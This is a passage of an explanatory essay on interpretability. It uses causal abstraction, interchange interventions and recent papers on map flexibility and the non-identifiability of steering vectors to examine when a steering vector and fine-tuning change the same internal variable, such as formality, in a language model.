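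The engineer with the formal email model can borrow this approach. Formality has no exact update rule, but the responses to some requests depend on it predictably. She could ask each copy to continue an email in French, where a formal writer addresses the reader as "vous" and an informal one as "tu", or to make the next paragraph slightly more casual than it otherwise would be. She should give both copies the same half-written email in a neutral tone, just as Shih and colleagues left the old bit in the text, so that neither copy can pick up formality from its own earlier sentences.

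If the two copies respond similarly to many such requests, including ones unlike the training letters, they probably have similar values of the same variable. If the steered copy writes stiff English but chooses "tu" in French, the vector has probably changed its English wording without setting a general level of formality. If only the fine-tuned copy responds correctly, training may have enabled it to use a variable that the original model couldn't, as happened with the hidden bit when the model learned to write out each state. We would then learn little about what training changed by steering the original model, even if the two copies wrote equally formal emails.

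## A formal account of when two edits set one variable

The engineer could run every test suggested so far without knowing exactly what it means for several thousand activations to contain one variable called formality. The theory of causal abstraction defines when a simple causal model accurately summarizes a detailed one. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a version broad enough to describe both steering and fine-tuning.

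### Two models and a map between them

The detailed model is the network, with a variable for every activation. The simple model might have three variables, with the request influencing formality and formality influencing the greeting. An alignment map connects the two models by assigning each simple variable a group of activations and a rule for converting the group's values into a value of that variable. It leaves out the remaining activations. The groups can't overlap, but researchers may first rotate the activations into new coordinates, so a group can consist of directions instead of individual neurons.

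Now suppose somebody intervenes on the network. One way to describe the result is to run the edited network and translate its final state into the simple model's terms. Another is to translate the intervention and run the simple model. Causal abstraction requires both to give the same answer:

τ(result of intervention i on the network) = result of intervention ω(i) on the simple model

Here τ translates states and ω translates interventions. The equation has to hold for every intervention that has a translation.

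Total cholesterol fails this requirement in the first heart disease example. A map that keeps only the total assigns both diets the value "medium", but the patients end up with different risks, and the simple model can predict only one of those risks.

### Swapping values between runs

Researchers usually test an alignment with interchange interventions. They use activation patching to copy the activations assigned to a variable from one run of the network into another, make the same swap in the simple model, and compare the outputs.

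Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a task about two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. A simple algorithm checks each pair, then checks whether the two results agree. For the input triangle, triangle, triangle, square, only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false". For square, triangle, triangle, triangle, the first pair doesn't match. If we copy that result into the original run, both results are "no match" and the answer becomes "true".

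They also built a small network by hand to follow this algorithm, using four neurons for each comparison. Copying the first comparison's four activations between the same two runs also changes the network's answer to "true". Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output, and it is 100% for this network.

This method also assigns values to the network's activations. If an input gives formality the value 2 in the simple model, the activations it produces in the network also count as formality 2. Activations that no input produces have no value. A steering vector might therefore not set formality to any value if it is long enough to push the model well outside its normal range, as the tense and translation vectors may have done.

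### Adding a vector or changing a weight

An interchange intervention replaces a variable's value, whereas steering and fine-tuning change how the network computes that value. Geiger and colleagues therefore extend the theory to interventions that take a variable's existing equation and return a new one. If the old equation is f(x) = Wx, steering changes it to f(x) = Wx + αv, and a LoRA change makes it f(x) = (W + ΔW)x.

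Without further limits, this would allow any change that turns one network into another with the same variables. Geiger and colleagues therefore require sets of interventions that behave like setting separate variables. Changes to different variables must give the same result in either order, and a second change to the same variable must override the first. Setting individual digits of a number works this way. Changing the tens digit of 347 to 9 gives 397, and then changing it to 2 gives 327, the same result as changing it directly to 2.

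"Add v" doesn't meet this requirement, because doing it twice adds 2v. But we can also describe the same edit as replacing f with the particular function f + v. That description meets the requirement, because a later replacement would override this one. Whether a steering edit meets the requirement therefore depends partly on how researchers describe it.

Geiger and colleagues also warn against inferring too much from successful steering. If swaps between real runs have the predicted effects, researchers can use them to control the network, but successful steering doesn't imply that swaps would have those effects. Steering might change an activation that is the same for every input, which no swap could change. Researchers can still define the translation directly on steering edits. They may then learn how to control the network's reasoning, but according to Geiger and colleagues, the analysis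 won't explain how the network reasons.

### A definition, and an edit that fails it

We say that two edits set the same variable to the same value if the alignment map sends both to the same intervention on the simple model, and the simple model correctly predicts the effects of both edits.

The requirement that both edits map to the same intervention corresponds to the value check. The requirement that the simple model make correct predictions covers the effects and path checks, provided that the simple model includes the relevant off-target outcomes. If it leaves out arithmetic, for example, it makes no predictions about arithmetic, so an edit's side effects on arithmetic would go undetected.

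Take the simple model with three variables, and suppose that formality equals the grade of the request and the greeting's score is twice the formality. The network has an activation a, equal to the grade, and an activation d, which is 0 for every request. It computes the greeting's score as 2a + d. The map treats a as formality and leaves out d. These are the results for a request of grade 1:

| Edit | a | d | Formality under the map | Greeting predicted | Greeting produced |
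|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| steering adds 1 to a | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| training doubles a | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| training raises d to 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

All three edits produce the same greeting. Steering and the training that doubles a also set formality to the same value here, although they would give 3 and 4 respectively for a request of grade 2. The training that raises d fails because it doesn't change formality under the map, so the simple model predicts a greeting of 2, but the network produces 4. This is like the fine-tuned copy that learns "Dear Sir" as a stock phrase.

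Interchange interventions wouldn't reveal the problem. Swapping a between requests always has the predicted effect, and swapping d does nothing because d is always 0. The simple model gets a perfect score but is wrong about one of the edits the engineer cares about, so she has to test it on the edits themselves.

She could also rescue the failed edit by changing the map. Suppose formality is a + d/2 instead. Nothing changes for ordinary requests, since d is 0. But raising d to 2 now sets formality to 2, and the simple model correctly predicts a greeting of 4. If the greeting is all she wants to explain, this map is better than the original.

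Suppose we also measure whether the model uses "vous" or "tu" in French, and this choice depends only on a. Steering and raising d both set formality to 2 under the new map, but they affect this choice differently, so the formality value alone can't predict both results. Whether the two edits set one variable therefore depends on both the map and the outcomes we measure.

### Maps that can fit anything

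Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show how serious the freedom to choose a map can be. They prove that, with no limit on the map's complexity, any algorithm for a task counts as an abstraction of any network that performs it. The result covers interventions built from values that real inputs produce, and it rests on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
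- No layer produces the same activations for two different inputs.
- At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Because each input produces different activations, the activations identify the input. An unrestricted map can therefore act as a lookup table, giving each variable whatever value the algorithm requires. After a swap, it can convert the swapped values into activations that lead to the required output. The map is then carrying out the algorithm itself, so the match provides no evidence about how the network computes its output.

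The experiments go further than the theorem because they include networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested untrained Pythia models of several sizes, with random weights, on sentences like the one about Mary and John, where the model has to name the person who receives something. A flexible nonlinear map gave perfect interchange scores. Flexible maps also removed apparent differences between layers. In a small network trained to compare pairs, linear maps had suggested that the comparisons became harder to manipulate in the third layer, but nonlinear maps worked almost perfectly in every layer.

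In practice, flexible maps did not fit one candidate algorithm for the paired-comparison task, which first copies the first item and then computes the answer in one step. The algorithm scored only about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their nonlinear maps.

One reply is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate activations but can't act as an unrestricted lookup table. In a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the linear map's score roughly followed the model's own performance during training, while an eight-layer nonlinear map scored almost perfectly throughout. This makes the linear result look more meaningful, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify that intuition formally. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it may also have learned part of the task. A linear map may also miss information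 that a model stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, because a match is nearly meaningless unless the map is restricted, and any restriction requires an assumption about how models store information. Geiger and colleagues would rather not build linearity into the theory, and treat the choice of features as a hypothesis that experiments can refute.

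Another reply is to require that the map generalise. The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, it scored poorly. Maps did transfer to new examples similar to the training ones, so an ordinary held-out test may be too easy.

For the engineer, this suggests fitting a linear map on the original model's responses to ordinary requests and finalizing it before she looks at either edited copy. The map should also work on kinds of text she didn't use to fit it. If she fitted a separate flexible map to each copy, she could probably make almost any two edits appear to set the same formality.

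### Several perfect explanations of one network

Even perfect scores under strict tests may not identify a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks to compute Boolean functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The networks were small enough that the researchers could exhaustively check a very large number of possible explanations.

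One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another checks whether only the first is true or only the second is. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons. Both had perfect interchange scores, and each matched several groups of neurons. When they started from parts of the network instead of algorithms, they found many that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and more than one valid interpretation of the same part.

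Scientists often accept several explanations of one event when the explanations answer different questions or use different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by fixing both the behaviour to explain and the standard of success. They counted two explanations as incompatible if the explanations proposed different algorithms or placed the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

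XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. A language model handles far more inputs, which may rule out many alternative explanations. But it also has many more neurons among which a match could be found, so we can't infer from the small networks how common the problem is in large ones.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses. Researchers could give up on uniqueness and accept any explanation that lets them predict or control the network. They could instead adopt stricter criteria, or require different kinds of evidence to support the same explanation.

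Comparing two edits may not require a unique map. If several maps fit the original model equally well, the engineer can apply each of them to her two copies. If the verdict is the same under every map, it doesn't depend on which map is correct. If the verdicts differ, her tests have not yet settled whether the edits set the same variable.

### Vectors that behaviour may not distinguish

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a vector's effect on behaviour can't identify the direction that represents a trait. They assume that the network's computations are smooth enough for a linear approximation, that the prompts are varied, and that some changes to the activation affect the output. Under the approximation, adding a vector v changes the output scores by

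αJv

where the matrix J describes how the scores respond to small changes in the activation. If there is a direction v₀ with Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect. This explains how training runs with different random seeds could find different vectors that work equally well.

The argument is sound for a single prompt if such a direction exists. But J differs between prompts, so a direction with no effect on one may have an effect on another. Language models also have far more possible tokens than numbers in an activation, so nothing guarantees that any direction has exactly zero effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely instead on most directions having very little effect, and support this by showing that Llama's activations vary appreciably in only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. But variation doesn't quite measure effect, since a direction that hardly varies on ordinary prompts may still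 affect the output when somebody changes it, like the activation d in the example. They acknowledge that they did not verify that the directions that hardly vary are the same as those with very little effect.

They also steered a Llama and a Qwen model towards five traits, including formality. Adding a random perpendicular vector of length one to the steering vector hardly changed the trait scores. The average difference was about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below their threshold of 0.2. In another test, two vectors for sentiment pointed in partly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.54) but gave scores only 0.19 standard deviations apart. That could mean very different vectors have the same effect, or that neither had much effect on sentiment at the strength used.

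The supposedly equivalent vectors still changed the rest of the output considerably. Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how far steering moved the next-token scores, and how much further the scores moved when they added a perpendicular vector of the same length.

| Trait | Model | Shift from steering | Further shift from the perpendicular vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| formality | Llama | 119 | 64 |
| formality | Qwen | 44 | 41 |
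| truthfulness | Llama | 206 | 121 |
| truthfulness | Qwen | 113 | 118 |

They consider the perpendicular vector's effect small because replacing the steering vector with a random one changed the scores more. But that replacement also removes the steering vector's own effect. If the two effects are roughly perpendicular, we would expect a shift of √(119² + 64²) ≈ 135 for formality in Llama, and they measured 137. The comparison therefore gives little reason to think the perpendicular vector had an unusually small effect.

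These results support the narrower conclusion that a formality score can't distinguish vectors that have different effects on other parts of the text. Off-target outcomes may distinguish them. If two vectors had the same effect on every output for every prompt, the difference between them wouldn't matter to the engineer, since her simple model would make the same correct predictions for both.

Venkatesh and Kurapath describe another ambiguity that could make the engineer's fixed map unreliable. Suppose training swaps two activations and also swaps the weights that receive them. The model behaves the same, but a steering vector (0, 1) now has to be (1, 0). More generally, multiplying a layer's activations by an invertible matrix doesn't change the model's behavior if the next layer's weights compensate. With a fixed map, the engineer might therefore conclude that fine-tuning destroyed formality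 when it had only moved it. If her map stops working on the fine-tuned copy, she could fit another linear map on that copy and test it on unfamiliar requests. To compare edits under the two maps, she would then have to show that both measure the same thing.

### A control handle or a represented variable

Joshi and colleagues distinguish changing refusal from finding the refusal mechanism, and they apply the same distinction to steering vectors. A vector that reliably raises and lowers formality is a control handle. The model represents formality along that vector only if the direction carries an internal variable that the model normally uses to produce formal text.

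They suggest three kinds of evidence that would help close the gap. The vector should keep working on different kinds of text, and its effects should be specific to the concept. Ideally, it should also fit into a causal abstraction, so that the effect of changing it combines correctly with the model's other computations. The hidden-bit experiments came close to this, because the model applied different moves correctly to the edited state. Most steering vectors, including those that work very well, have not passed such a test.

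Researchers' ability to tell variables apart also depends on what they can do to the model. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, where one is magnetised and only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, if all the formal requests in an experiment are also long, no analysis of those requests alone can separate formality from length. The engineer would need short formal requests and long casual ones.

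A pragmatic researcher may not care whether a vector acts on a represented variable, as long as it makes email formal and causes no problems. Neel Nanda and colleagues argue for choosing measurable tasks that would advance a larger goal, and judging methods by their results. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task supports wider claims only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the test but fail elsewhere.

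The engineer can be pragmatic if she only wants to send formal email, but not if she wants to use the steered copy to predict the side effects of fine-tuning.

No formal test defines formality, though, so before fitting a map she has to decide whether it includes politeness, whether legal jargon counts, and whether a letter can be both formal and warm. Woodward's criteria for choosing variables narrow the options but don't settle these questions. If an algorithm finds the variables instead, somebody still has to choose its data and objective. Joshi and colleagues point out that many sets of features can satisfy such an objective equally well, including sets that mix concepts a person would keep separate.

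The choice is partly subjective, but it needn't be arbitrary. The engineer can write down her definition, have people or a language model apply it to sample letters, and publish the ratings for others to check. They can then test whether her simple model predicts what the two copies do. A colleague who counts politeness as part of formality might reach a different verdict about the same copies. For example, if steering made the letters stiff and training made them courteous, a scale that counts both qualities could give them the same score, while a scale for stiffness alone would not.
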